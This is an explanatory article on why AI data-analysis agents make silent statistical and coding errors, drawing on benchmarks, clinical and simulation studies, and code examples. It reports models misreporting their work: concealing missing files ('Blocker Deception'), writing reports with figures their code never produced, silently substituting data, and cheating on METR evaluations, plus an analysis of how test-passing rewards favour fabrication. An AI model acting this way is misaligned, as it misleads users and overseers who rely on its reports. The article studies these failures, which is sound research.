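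Stoisser and colleagues removed only the metric from 61 other tasks. Between 5 and 18% of runs then optimised the wrong metric. Another 8 to 49% submitted something close to no model, such as a constant prediction, but ambiguity was not the main reason. GPT-5.4 Nano had the highest rate, 49%, and still submitted such results in 46% of runs when it could ask about the metric.

The agents were also poor at judging when to ask. Under instructions that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94% of the unclear targets and never about a clear one, which is close to ideal. GPT-5.4 asked about none of the missing metrics. Under more permissive instructions, agents asked questions about clear tasks, often about style.

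Real tables rarely have two equally plausible columns called `val_1` and `val_2`, so the percentages do not measure how often agents misread everyday requests. But a real table may well have `revenue_gross` and `revenue_net`, and a request to predict revenue would pose the same problem.

### One hospital analysis in 27 runs

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, examines an agent's work on a medical analysis, from the plan to the written conclusions. The researchers, from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, used public data from an earlier study of patients given injections for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The data cover 118,255 clinic visits and 7,802 eyes, though the abstract gives the number of eyes as the number of patients.

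Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in three modes: Chat, Code and Cowork, the most autonomous. It received three kinds of instructions in each mode, three times each, for 27 runs in all. In nine runs it only proposed research questions. In another nine it had to write a plan and carry it out, and in the last nine it received a detailed plan. Of the 18 analyses in the last two groups, 17 finished.

In all nine of its plans, the agent chose suitable methods for data on the time until an event. The simplest estimates were almost identical across completed runs. The median time for an eye to reach good vision, defined as reading 70 letters on a standard chart, was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every one.

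The errors occurred when the agent turned the plan into code. When the agent wrote its own plan, all six Chat and Code runs analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978, because they used a strict inequality (such as < instead of ≤) to decide which eyes qualified. Rerunning the analysis in Chat or Code would therefore have produced the same wrong count. One Cowork run also analysed 5,794 eyes.

The detailed plan largely fixed the count, which was right in seven of the eight completed runs, but all eight made a different error. The main analysis used a Cox model, which estimates how a characteristic changes the rate at which an event happens. The plan said to leave the number of injections out of the formula and explained why, but the runs included it. The reference analysis gave a hazard ratio of 1.434 for starting vision, which means that eyes starting five letters better reached good vision at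 a 43% higher rate. Four runs gave ratios between 1.22 and 1.26, while the other four stayed near 1.43 despite the same error.

A good plan did not guarantee good code. One of the two best plans excluded the injection count, but the agent's script included it. The other specified vision as a number, but the script treated it as categories and crashed. The agent repaired the script and reported the new results without mentioning the change. The vaguest plan produced the most accurate selection of eyes.

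Some unusual figures were correct. Several runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 because they expressed it per letter of vision instead of per five letters. This is equivalent to the reference result, since 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.436, and the runs labelled it correctly.

The researchers rated 8 of the 17 written summaries fully satisfactory and found minor issues in seven. The other two had errors that could mislead a doctor:

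- One summary concluded that the drug aflibercept was better at restoring good vision, although the original study had found no difference between the drugs.
- Another stated that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time, the reverse of the true result, and called this paradoxical. The agent had switched from R to Python and split the follow-up into too many intervals, with 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The same run overstated how well the model ranked patients, at 0.867 instead of 0.749.

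The reference analysis also had faults. Its code did not account for patients who contributed more than one eye, the error described at the start of this section, and some of its variables violated the Cox model's assumption that a hazard ratio stays constant over time. The agent never saw that code but made the same omission, and none of its runs tested the assumption. Comparing results with the reference values cannot reveal a fault that both analyses share. When the researchers later asked explicitly for such checks, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs.

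The study covers one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned, so its counts are a poor guide to error rates elsewhere. They do show that correct methods in a plan are weak evidence that the code is correct.

### Knowing a method and applying it

Larger benchmarks show a similar gap between knowing a method and using it correctly. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has 404 questions on 18 statistical topics. About half are textbook questions. The other 198 come with data, and the model must pick one of 35 statistical functions, set its options and interpret the output. GPT-5.1 got 68.6% of all questions right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 66.3%. Every model did worse on the questions with data.

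Zhu and colleagues examined 38 questions that DeepSeek-V3 failed and Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, answered correctly. They classified 74% of the failures as statistical errors, such as running an outlier check when the question needed a test of variances, or misreading a p-value. The rest were technical errors, such as an option of the wrong type.

But the software around a model also mattered. DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.5% of the practical questions correctly in the basic setup and 85.4% with CrewAI, a framework for organising agents, so a lack of statistical knowledge does not explain many of its failures in the basic setup. The questions are harder than average because Zhu and colleagues rewrote or dropped many that two older models could answer.

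StatABench also has 30 open-ended projects from modelling competitions, for which agents wrote full reports. The better of two agent systems, both using DeepSeek-V3, averaged 61.9 out of 100. Another language model graded the reports, though its average scores were close to those of human graders.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, sorted their questions by the kind of claim the answer supports. They tested 15 models on artificial datasets generated by a known process, and also tested some of them on real datasets. The table gives the percentage of open-ended answers that were correct on the artificial data.

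| Kind of question | GPT-5.4 | Average of five closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the data | 94.8 | 91.1 |
| Test a claim about a wider population | 67.3 | 55.5 |
| Search for patterns | 53.8 | 48.1 |
| Estimate the effect of an intervention | 52.8 | 37.1 |
| Explain the process behind a result | 47.0 | 34.0 |
| Predict unseen values | 34.5 | 33.0 |

The researchers then recorded the first mistake in each wrong answer. Small models often started by choosing the wrong variables. Stronger models misread the task and its variables less often but still chose or applied methods wrongly. GPT-5.4's errors were mostly of this type, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often ran the intended method but misjudged how the variables were related.

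Part of this pattern comes from how errors are counted. An answer that goes wrong at the start cannot also count as a later error, so a model that misinterprets fewer tasks has more chances to fail later. Shi, Ren and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing each kind of error by the number of answers in which it could have occurred. The low scores may also partly reflect unfamiliar conventions. After training on similar questions, the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, rose from 5.0% to 53.1%, close to GPT-5.4's 58.3%. The models returned structured written answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that run code and can check its output.

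Using executable code, *DARE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between not knowing a function and misusing it. The experiment gave 100 statistical tasks in R to agents built on ten models. The agents got 31.8% right without help and 62.2% right when a search tool supplied the documentation of suitable functions. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without the documentation improvised a method and reported an interval from −137 to 435 for a measure of variation. With the documentation, it used the requested procedure and got the correct interval, from −34 to 170.

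Of the 378 runs that still failed with the documentation, 209 reported a wrong statistical value. In one task, all ten models had the documentation for the right function but fitted a different version of the statistical model from the one requested.

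## Why language models write such code

Gaps in statistical knowledge explain only part of these errors, because models often go wrong even with a sound plan or the right documentation. Four other explanations have some support. Models may imitate public code that contains the same mistakes. They get feedback about crashes but not about wrong numbers. They lack facts about the data that no file contains, and they are under pressure to deliver a result. The evidence is strongest for missing facts, because agents made fewer errors when researchers let them ask for those facts. The evidence for imitation is the weakest, since it is mostly that the models' code resembles published code.

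### Imitation of public code

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection that includes public code. Suppose 70% of the public notebooks that scale and split their data do the scaling before the split, which is a mistake. A model that reproduces these frequencies makes the mistake in 70% of such scripts, and a model that always writes the most likely next line makes it every time. Later training can change how often the model makes the mistake, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

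Many public notebooks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. Competitors there usually get a training file with the target and a test file without it, and a common shortcut is to stack the two files and preprocess them together:

```python
# mostly harmless in a competition: the test file has no target column
both = pd.concat([train, test])
both["city_size"] = both.groupby("city")["city"].transform("count")

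# the same habit on one complete table, where every row has its target
df["city_rate"] = df.groupby("city")["left"].transform("mean")
```

The shortcut does little harm in a competition, but a model that learns it may also use it on a complete table, where it can leak the answer.

*SEMPIPES* (Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter, 2026) presents a tool that has language models write individual steps of a pipeline. It lists susceptibility to leakage as a common problem of systems that generate whole pipelines, and notes that those systems report promising results on narrow benchmarks derived from Kaggle. These observations fit the imitation explanation but don't establish it. For several of the systems, neither the generated code nor a record of the agent's steps is public, so it is hard for outsiders to trace the source of a leak.

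A more concrete case comes from *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of 641 data-science problems drawn from public notebooks and textbooks. Its builders chose the highest-voted Kaggle notebooks, had GPT-5 and Grok-4 turn them into questions with reference answers, and asked two experts to review the results. One question asks for the sentiment of 732 social media posts. The method is VADER, which looks words up in a dictionary of positive and negative terms. The reference answer first strips each post down to word stems, and many stems are not in the dictionary:

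| Post | Stems | Score from stems | Score from original post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoying a beautiful day at the park! | enjoy beauti day park | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Traffic was terrible this morning. | traffic terribl morn | 0.00 | −0.48 |
| Just finished an amazing workout! | finish amaz workout | 0.00 | 0.62 |

Stemming helps programs that count words, because it merges "finish" with "finished". Stemming before a dictionary lookup destroys information, so the complaint about traffic is scored as neutral. The reference answer classifies 31% of all posts as neutral, compared with 11% when the original posts are scored. A popular notebook misapplied a standard cleaning routine, and the mistake passed from there into an answer key that experts approved.

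Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the original posts instead of copying the routine, and its report included the reason. This counts against the idea that models simply repeat the most common code. GPT-4.1-mini's ventilator script has a comment about splitting by breath "to avoid leakage", which also suggests that models learn both the rule and the habit of breaking it from public text. A decisive experiment would train one model on notebooks as people wrote them and another on corrected copies, then compare the leaks in their scripts. Until someone runs it, imitation is a plausible cause, but how much it contributes is unknown.

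### Feedback that reacts to crashes

A data-analysis agent works in a loop, which *DSAEval* writes roughly as follows:

```
code(t), thought(t) = agent(question, history, output(t − 1))
output(t)           = environment(code(t))
```

At each step, the agent writes code based on the question, the earlier steps and the latest output. The environment runs the code and returns any printed output, charts or error messages. The agent stops when it decides it has an answer or runs out of steps. *DSAEval* allows 20 steps.

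An agent can see from an error message that something is wrong, and usually on which line, but a wrong number looks the same as a right one. This difference matters most when a crash is the only visible sign of a deeper problem, because the agent can stop the crash without fixing the problem.

Suppose a shop wants to predict which customers will leave, using only the number of orders each has placed. The customer table stores customer IDs as text, such as "17". The order table stores them as decimals, such as 17.0, because pandas converts a column of whole numbers to decimals when some entries are blank.

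```python
# step 1: ValueError, because one key is text and the other is a number
table = customers.merge(order_counts, on="customer_id", how="left")

# step 2: runs, but 17.0 becomes "17.0", which never matches "17"
order_counts["customer_id"] = order_counts["customer_id"].astype(str)
table = customers.merge(order_counts, on="customer_id", how="left")

# step 3: ValueError, because n_orders is blank in every row
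model.fit(table[["n_orders"]], table["left"])

# step 4: runs, with n_orders equal to 0 in every row
table["n_orders"] = table["n_orders"].fillna(0)
model.fit(table[["n_orders"]], table["left"])

# corrected step 2: turns 17.0 into "17" before the join
order_counts["customer_id"] = order_counts["customer_id"].astype("Int64").astype(str)
```

If 30% of customers left, the final model predicts that everyone stays and has an accuracy of about 70%, which does not look wrong. Both error messages were signs of the mismatched keys, and both repairs were ordinary. Filling the blanks with zero is even correct after a left join that works.

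The loop still does more good than harm. Suppose that of 100 first drafts, 60 are right, 10 run but give a wrong result, and 30 crash. If the agent repairs 24 of the crashes properly and only stops the other six from crashing, leaving their results wrong, right answers rise from 60 to 84. Silent errors also rise, from 10 to 16, and no visible failures remain. This is consistent with Yan and colleagues' audit, in which most failed runs ended in a normal-looking answer. If the agent also searches for the highest score, it will tend to keep scripts with leaks.

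The main step of Claude's sentiment analysis was sound, but Claude stopped looking for errors too early because the code ran without crashing. The file came with 279 different emotion labels, and Claude decided to compare them with VADER's classifications, although the question had not asked for this comparison. It wrote lists of positive and negative keywords and a rule that called every other label neutral. The rule made 422 of the 732 posts neutral, including any with labels such as "Renewed Effort". VADER had classified only 82 posts as neutral, so the two had to disagree on at least 340 posts, and agreement could not exceed 54% however well VADER performed. Claude reported agreement of 42.62% and attributed the gap to nuances in the original labels, although its own output included the counts that revealed the fault. A language model that graded the work gave the reasoning and the code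 8 out of 10 each, and its written analysis doesn't mention the rule.

Automatic checks often miss these errors too. Before SemPipes accepts a generated step, it parses the code, runs it on a sample of the data and checks properties such as the shape of the resulting table. In the customer example, the table with zero orders in every row has the right shape, so it would pass the shape check.

An agent can react to more than crashes if it produces informative output. In one *DSAEval* run, a Grok model plotted intermediate results on images of handwritten digits and then changed the settings it used to separate them. Three models scored 2 to 11% higher on four kinds of task when they could view their own charts, although several of the individual gains were within the range of chance. The feedback agents usually get therefore explains why they miss errors by default, but they can keep looking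 for errors after code runs without crashing.

### Rewards during training

The same imbalance may affect how models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) states that the company used reinforcement learning on real-world programming tasks to train GPT-5-Codex, a coding model, partly so that it would run tests repeatedly until they passed.

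Training a model to pass tests can reward fabrication when the tests don't check everything that matters. Suppose an input file is missing, so no honest solution exists, and the reward is 1 for passing and 0 otherwise. A model that reports the missing file gets 0, while one that makes up a file gets 1 unless the grader catches it. If the grader catches a share d of made-up files, a model that makes one up gets an average reward of 1 − d, which is more than 0 for any d below 1.

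Developers can change this by rewarding honest reports and penalising inventions. With a reward r for an honest report and a penalty c for a detected invention, inventing pays only if

```
(1 − d) − d · c > r
```

For r = 0.5 and c = 1, this means d < 0.25, so honesty is the better policy if the grader catches more than a quarter of the inventions. Silent methodological errors are a hard case because a grader that runs the code can easily notice a crash, but d may be close to zero for an invented column.

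Graders can also reward the wrong result when nobody invents anything. Another *DSAEval* question asks for a forecast of a wind turbine's power. The forecasting model must train on the first 5,000 readings, forecast 15 steps ahead and compare the forecast with "the next 15 observations (index 1000 to 1014)". But readings 1,000 to 1,014 come about 4,000 readings before the forecast period. MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from Xiaomi, used those index numbers and got an average error of 77%. The answer key has 2.6%, and the judge gave MiMo-V2-Flash's result 2 out of 10.

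The answer key gives an average forecast error of about 11 and a correlation of zero between forecast and reality. These figures can't both describe the readings that MiMo-V2-Flash used, which ranged from 347 to 687, because forecasts that close would have to rise and fall with the readings. The key's numbers must come from data that the question doesn't describe. *DSAEval* suggests using records of its runs to train future agents, and training that used this score as the reward would discourage a model from following the instructions.

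Recent models show behaviour that such rewards could produce. *GPT-5.6 Sol Cheats the Test* (2026), a blog post, reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR detected it so often that its estimates of the model's ability became unstable. The post also says that OpenAI's own documentation describes fabricated research results and cases where the model replaced infrastructure it could not find. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a commentator's unmeasured impression that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

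The cheating is well documented, but the claim that rewards for passing tests cause it is still an inference, though a reasonable one. A model might also fabricate results because of the instructions in a particular test, or because its earlier training text contains confident reports and few admissions of failure. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards and compare how often each hides a failure.

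### Facts that the table does not contain

Some errors would remain even if a model knew all of statistics and had perfect incentives, because the right code depends on facts it never receives. When SemPipes asks a language model to write a step, the prompt includes the data's size, column names and summary statistics, the user's instruction, and details of the surrounding pipeline. Ovcharenko and colleagues include these details to tailor the code to the data, but a column's name and average rarely show when its values were recorded.

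Suppose two banks want to predict, at the time of a loan application, whether the customer will default. Both have a column called `n_calls`, the number of phone calls with the customer. The first bank stops counting on the day of the application, so the column is a fair feature. The second keeps counting, so its column leaks the outcome by including calls from debt collectors to customers who stopped paying.

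If the two tables have the same column names and similar statistics, any rule that relies only on these must treat them alike and will be wrong for one. If 30% of such tables are like the second bank's, the best rule is to keep the column, which is wrong 30% of the time. A more capable model given the same description can't do better.

The data sometimes contain a clue that there is a leak. If customers who defaulted had 14 calls on average and the others had two, a careful analyst would ask why. But a strong association doesn't prove a leak, since some legitimate features are strong too, and dropping every strong feature would throw away the most useful ones.

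It can be just as unclear what one row stands for. A hospital table with the columns `patient_id`, `date` and `cost` could have one row per visit or one row per item on a bill:

```python
# right if each row is a visit, wrong if each row is an item on a bill
n_visits = df.groupby("patient_id").size()

# right if no patient has two visits on one day
n_visits = df.groupby("patient_id")["date"].nunique()
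```

Two rows with the same patient and date might be two items from one visit or two visits on one day. The correct line of code depends on how the hospital records its data, which can be learned only from someone who knows or from documentation.

The best evidence for this explanation is Stoisser and colleagues' experiment with unclear targets, in which the same models chose the right column far more often when they could ask a question.

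*DSAEval* offers weaker support. Its graders mentioned a problem with understanding the data in 39.2% of imperfect answers and a problem with methods or statistics in 35.3%. An answer counted as imperfect if it scored below 10 out of 10, as all but six of 8,314 did. Some of the problems with understanding the data also concern facts that the agent had but misread. The benchmark is poorly suited to studying missing facts, because its reviewers rejected questions that were vague or depended on information the agent could not get. Rejecting them makes the test fairer, but it also means that high scores on such benchmarks are weak evidence of how a model handles a request that leaves something out, as everyday requests often do.

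Newer models may ask clarifying questions more often. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, the company's coding agent, the model can ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer on consequential decisions.

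This is a developer's description of its own product. One weakness of the policy is that the model can recognise a consequential gap only if it first identifies that a column could mean something else. If it takes `n_calls` to mean calls before the application, it will have no reason to ask what the column means. Mowshowitz also found the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, poor at working out what the user wants, despite its skill at very hard problems.

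### Pressure to deliver an answer

When a request has no valid answer, a model can either report this or return something in the form the user expects. *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, a January 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes a test of which of these OpenAI's models would do. Jamie Twiss, who ran the test, heads Carrington Labs, a company that builds risk models for lenders.

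The test used a short script that asked for a column that did not exist:

```python
df = pd.read_csv("data.csv")
df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1   # KeyError: no such column

# GPT-5's repair, in simplified form: uses the row number instead
df["new_column"] = df.index + 1
```

Twiss gave the error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and told them to fix the error and return only the finished code. No change to the code could supply the missing data, so a good response would point out the missing column or help the user find the problem. By Twiss's count, GPT-4 gave a useful response in all ten trials. GPT-4.1 printed the list of existing columns in nine of ten. GPT-5 used the row number in place of the missing column every time, so its code ran but filled the new column with numbers unrelated to the missing data.

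Twiss's educated guess is that developers train coding assistants on signals from users. If a user accepts a suggestion and the code runs, the suggestion counts as a success. Inexperienced users accept code that runs whether or not it is right, so the models learn to write code that avoids errors instead of reporting them. This explanation combines a pressure to deliver with the reward problem, but Twiss had no access to the training process and could not confirm it.

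All the trials used one impossible task, most of the models came from one company, and the head of a company designed the test and judged the responses alone. These are greater weaknesses than the number of trials, since ten out of ten would be unlikely if GPT-5 did this in fewer than about 70% of cases. The column's name was also ambiguous. Every pandas table has an index, which by default is the row number, so a programmer might well guess that `index_value` refers to it. A missing column called `blood_pressure` would have been a stricter test. The instruction to omit commentary also discouraged the most natural honest response, although a model could still have written code that stops with a clear message. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times.

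*DSAEval* describes a related fault in complete analyses. After repeated crashes, some agents wrote final reports with accuracy figures, settings or model configurations that their code had never successfully produced. The setup discourages incomplete answers. The instructions require a final report with no numerical results left out and set a limit of 20 steps, but they do not include guidance on what to report if the analysis fails.

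The manual inspection of failed runs shows that these masked failures happen, but the paper gives no rate for them. The grading models had to record for every answer whether the code had produced the reported results, but the paper doesn't report how often it had. These records may also be unreliable. In the wind power example, the grading model marked MiMo-V2-Flash's report as inconsistent with its code, then wrote that the code had calculated the metrics correctly but that they differed from the answer key. That difference doesn't show that the report misdescribed the code.

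Yang and colleagues tested models on empty or inadequate files, with and without an instruction that forbade reporting failure. Without it, the models made up data almost as often but rarely concealed it. In that experiment, pressure from the instruction therefore explains the concealment much better than the fabrication. Explicitly allowing a model to answer that a result cannot be determined goes further than removing the prohibition.

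Concealment remains a problem in the latest models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception".

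If a model doesn't mention a missing file, an analyst's total can cover 11 months instead of 12. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced such omissions, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that wording affects what a model discloses. The reduction doesn't prove that pressure caused the omissions, since an instruction can suppress a behaviour whatever its cause. The instructions are part of Codex, not of the models, so a company that builds its own data-analysis agent on GPT-6.2 has to write and test similar instructions itself.

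## Why a wrong result is harder to catch than a crash

A missing file can cause either kind of failure. Suppose a script should add up a year of sales from 12 monthly files, and the December file never arrived:

```python
# crashes with a FileNotFoundError that names december.csv
months = [pd.read_csv(f"{name}.csv") for name in month_names]

# runs, and the total covers only 11 months
months = [pd.read_csv(path) for path in glob.glob("*.csv")]
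```

The crash shows when and on which line the script failed, before anyone has used the result. A program can detect the crash by running the script and checking whether it finishes, and can confirm a repair the same way, without any knowledge of sales. The second version returns a total that looks like any other, so someone has to count the files or know roughly what the year's sales were to notice the gap.

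Results of data analysis are rarely easy to check without already knowing the right answer. Substituting a solution into an equation shows whether it is right, but a model's accuracy on future patients is unknown until their outcomes are recorded, and a drug's true effect can never be observed directly. The usual substitute is a second analysis, which may contain the same mistake.

### Loud and silent errors in simulations

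*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors of AI agents that simulate atoms and molecules. An error is loud if the simulation crashes or gives an obviously impossible result, silent if it finishes with plausible but physically wrong data, and benign if it does no real harm. The category can depend on the size of the mistake. If the instructions specify a time step of 2 femtoseconds, a step of 1 only slows the simulation down, and a step of 10 crashes it. The medium-sized mistake, a step of 3, is the most dangerous because the simulation finishes with the wrong physics.

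One task was to measure how far lithium ions move through a battery liquid. The baseline agent, which ran on GPT-5-mini and could look things up in the simulation software's manual, got only 1 of 100 scripts right. The instructions required removing the motion of the whole system, but every failed script used an option that subtracts the average motion of the lithium ions alone. The resulting error can be small. If N ions move independently, the option multiplies their mean squared displacement by 1 − 1/N, so with 20 ions the result is 5% too low. Experts examined five baseline runs and found silent errors in all of them.

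Another task simulated copper atoms landing on a surface. The most common mistake was misplacing the region where the atoms appear, which causes a visible failure. When GPT-5.4 filled every role in the system, 64% of 50 scripts passed. Experts examined five and found two loud errors and no silent ones. Park and colleagues argue that an agent could recover from such failures because the simulation would crash before it produced complete data. The lithium result comes from the baseline agent and the copper result from a stronger one, so the two tasks are not a controlled comparison.

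Park and colleagues also ran a complete lithium analysis 30 times with their multi-agent system and 30 times with a single GPT-5 agent. The multi-agent system made four silent errors and no loud ones, while the single agent made 12 silent errors and one loud one. In four of the multi-agent runs, the data fell slightly short of the required quality. In three of the reports, the system noted this and recommended a longer simulation, so the experts rated the error benign. It left the warning out of the fourth report, so that error counted as silent.

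### Scores that look too good to question

Analysts usually look for mistakes when a result disappoints them, but a data leak raises the score. Suppose 100 pipelines should each score about 80%. Sixty are correct, 20 have a bug that lowers the score by ten points, and 20 have a leak that raises it by ten. An analyst who investigates every score below 75% finds all the bugs and none of the leaks. Of the 80 pipelines the analyst accepts, a quarter have leaks. An automated search makes this worse because it keeps the pipeline with the highest score.

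A check that flags scores as too high would need a realistic maximum, which we can work out for random numbers but seldom for real data. If a model that predicts which customers will leave has an AUC of 0.90, the score may be due to data leakage or to a good model.

### Tests that share the code's assumption

Programmers catch many silent bugs with unit tests, which run a piece of code on a small input and compare the output with an expected value. This works only if the expected value is right. In the next example, a model writes a feature for predicting today's sales and then a test for it:

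```python
def add_average(sales):
    # wrong: the three days include today, whose sales are the target
    sales["avg_3d"] = sales["units"].rolling(3).mean()
    return sales

def test_add_average():
    out = add_average(pd.DataFrame({"units": [10, 20, 30, 40]}))
    assert out["avg_3d"].iloc[3] == 30   # passes, but should expect 20
```

The test passes because the average of 20, 30 and 40 is 30, but the correct feature averages the three earlier days, which gives 20. If the model had written a test that expected 20, it would probably have written the feature differently.

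*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured how strongly buggy code influences the tests that models write for it. The researchers used 318 Java methods with known bugs and 11 models from 2025 or earlier. Each model wrote tests after seeing either the buggy or the repaired version of a method, and the researchers ran every test on both versions.

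| Share of all tests | Model saw buggy code | Model saw repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse the bug (pass only on the buggy version) | 3.84% | 0.46% |
| Catch the bug (pass only on the repaired version) | 2.98% | 8.51% |

Models that saw the buggy code wrote more tests that required the buggy behavior than tests that caught the bug. About 94% of the tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the repaired code, so they could not distinguish the two versions. Better models had the same problem, as those that wrote the most bug-catching tests from repaired code also tended to write the most tests requiring the buggy behavior from buggy code.

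Tests improved when the model wrote them from a description of what the code should do, without seeing the code. They improved much less when the model saw the description alongside the buggy code. These were ordinary programming bugs. A methodological error could be harder to remove this way because the description may repeat it. For example, "the average of the last three days" describes both the right and the wrong version of the sales feature.

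### Reruns that repeat the error

Running an agent several times and comparing the answers can reveal errors, but it is less reliable when the errors share a cause. If each run has a 0.2 probability of being wrong and the errors are independent, the probability that three runs are all wrong is 0.2³ = 0.008. But if a single cause, such as a misleading column name, means that either every run is wrong or none is, the probability that all are wrong stays at 0.2 however many runs there are.

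Real cases can lie between these extremes. If s is the chance that a shared cause makes every run err, and q is the chance that a run errs when it does not, then the chance that k runs all err is

```
s + (1 − s) · qᵏ
```

Adding runs shrinks the second term, but the total never falls below s. The table covers three runs, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. Its last column assumes that all wrong runs give the same wrong answer.

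| Cause of the errors | All three runs err | Three matching answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (s = 0) | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| About half shared (s = 0.1) | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| Fully shared (s = 0.2) | 20% | 20% |

In the available evidence, errors often share a cause. All 99 failed lithium scripts misused the same option, and in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, six runs miscounted the eyes in the same way. Repeating a check can also fail to add independent evidence. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model examined 24 prediction models with planted flaws, three times each. It found 23 of the flaws in all three runs and missed the other in all three.

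Using different language models is only a limited safeguard, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models when both were wrong, especially between accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Multiple-choice questions offer few ways to be wrong, so models that write code from scratch may agree on errors less often.

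### Eight weeks of one agent system

Tests and reruns miss some errors that people notice when they read the output. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant built on language models. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as a daily digest of news and notes, and sent the results to its owner. People reading the results found about 70% of the failures. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks.

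In one case, a component looked for a settings file in three wrong places, then ran without the settings for five days. The unit tests passed because their sample folders had the same wrong layout. In another case, a bug gave a model error messages in place of news, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face.

The 60-day failure was in a backup to an external disk. The operating system blocked both the backup and the tools meant to find the cause. The tools returned empty output, which was recorded as normal during the diagnosis.

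Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the system's automatic audit, as it stood before each one, would have prevented none of them. Checks that Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. Developers can therefore write tests for a silent error, but usually only after someone has found it once.

This evidence comes from a single system, whose failures were not in modelling code. Tests found almost none of the failures partly because Wu recorded only those that had escaped automatic detection. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are also missing from the record. The owner could see that a digest was shallow or had not arrived, but a reported accuracy of 84% looks no different when the correct figure is 80%. Looking at the output may therefore reveal a smaller share of modelling errors than of this system's failures.

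### How well people check analyses

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), ten people who work in marketing and sales read explanations of eight analyses written by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, and listed the faults they found. Each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best participants earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

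No flaw was obvious to all ten participants, and some that could have led to bad decisions went unnoticed by everyone. Five noticed that an analysis meant to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 had tried only $1,000. Most overlooked that an analysis of sales peaks had ignored holidays, although they knew the business. Participants noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones, which is a problem because many methodological errors are omissions.

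In a second survey, with 18 people, Virk and Liu divided the explanations into clear steps. Eight of nine participants then noticed the pricing error, but the new layout made little difference to how many noticed most of the other flaws. The participants saw explanations, not code, and none had worked in programming or data science, so the results may not apply to trained analysts.

Specialists have better means of checking, but they also need more than the agent's answer. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) describes ten biologists using Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own tissue images. All ten inspected images to judge the results, and eight had trouble following what the agent was doing. After a first failed attempt, one needed 24 minutes to get a usable view of the data. Biologists can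 see in an image whether the computed outline of a cell follows its real edge, but an analyst working with a table of customers has only their own expectations to compare it with. Experienced analysts seem more likely to form such expectations and check them, based on an earlier study described in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025).

The largest experiment used analyses that people wrote. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science study and find errors in its code. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and the AI-led teams had to leave the reading of the paper, code and data to ChatGPT.

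| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 94% | 1.70 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 |

In a 2024 experiment, teams tried to reproduce published studies, some of which had known coding errors. Nearly all the human-only teams got the published numbers by running the original code, but the method behind a reproducible number can still be wrong. Teams with free use of ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. The reason is unclear, though they may have relied too much on the AI. The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current models, so it is poor evidence of how much AI can help today.

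### Are silent errors in AI-written code any worse?

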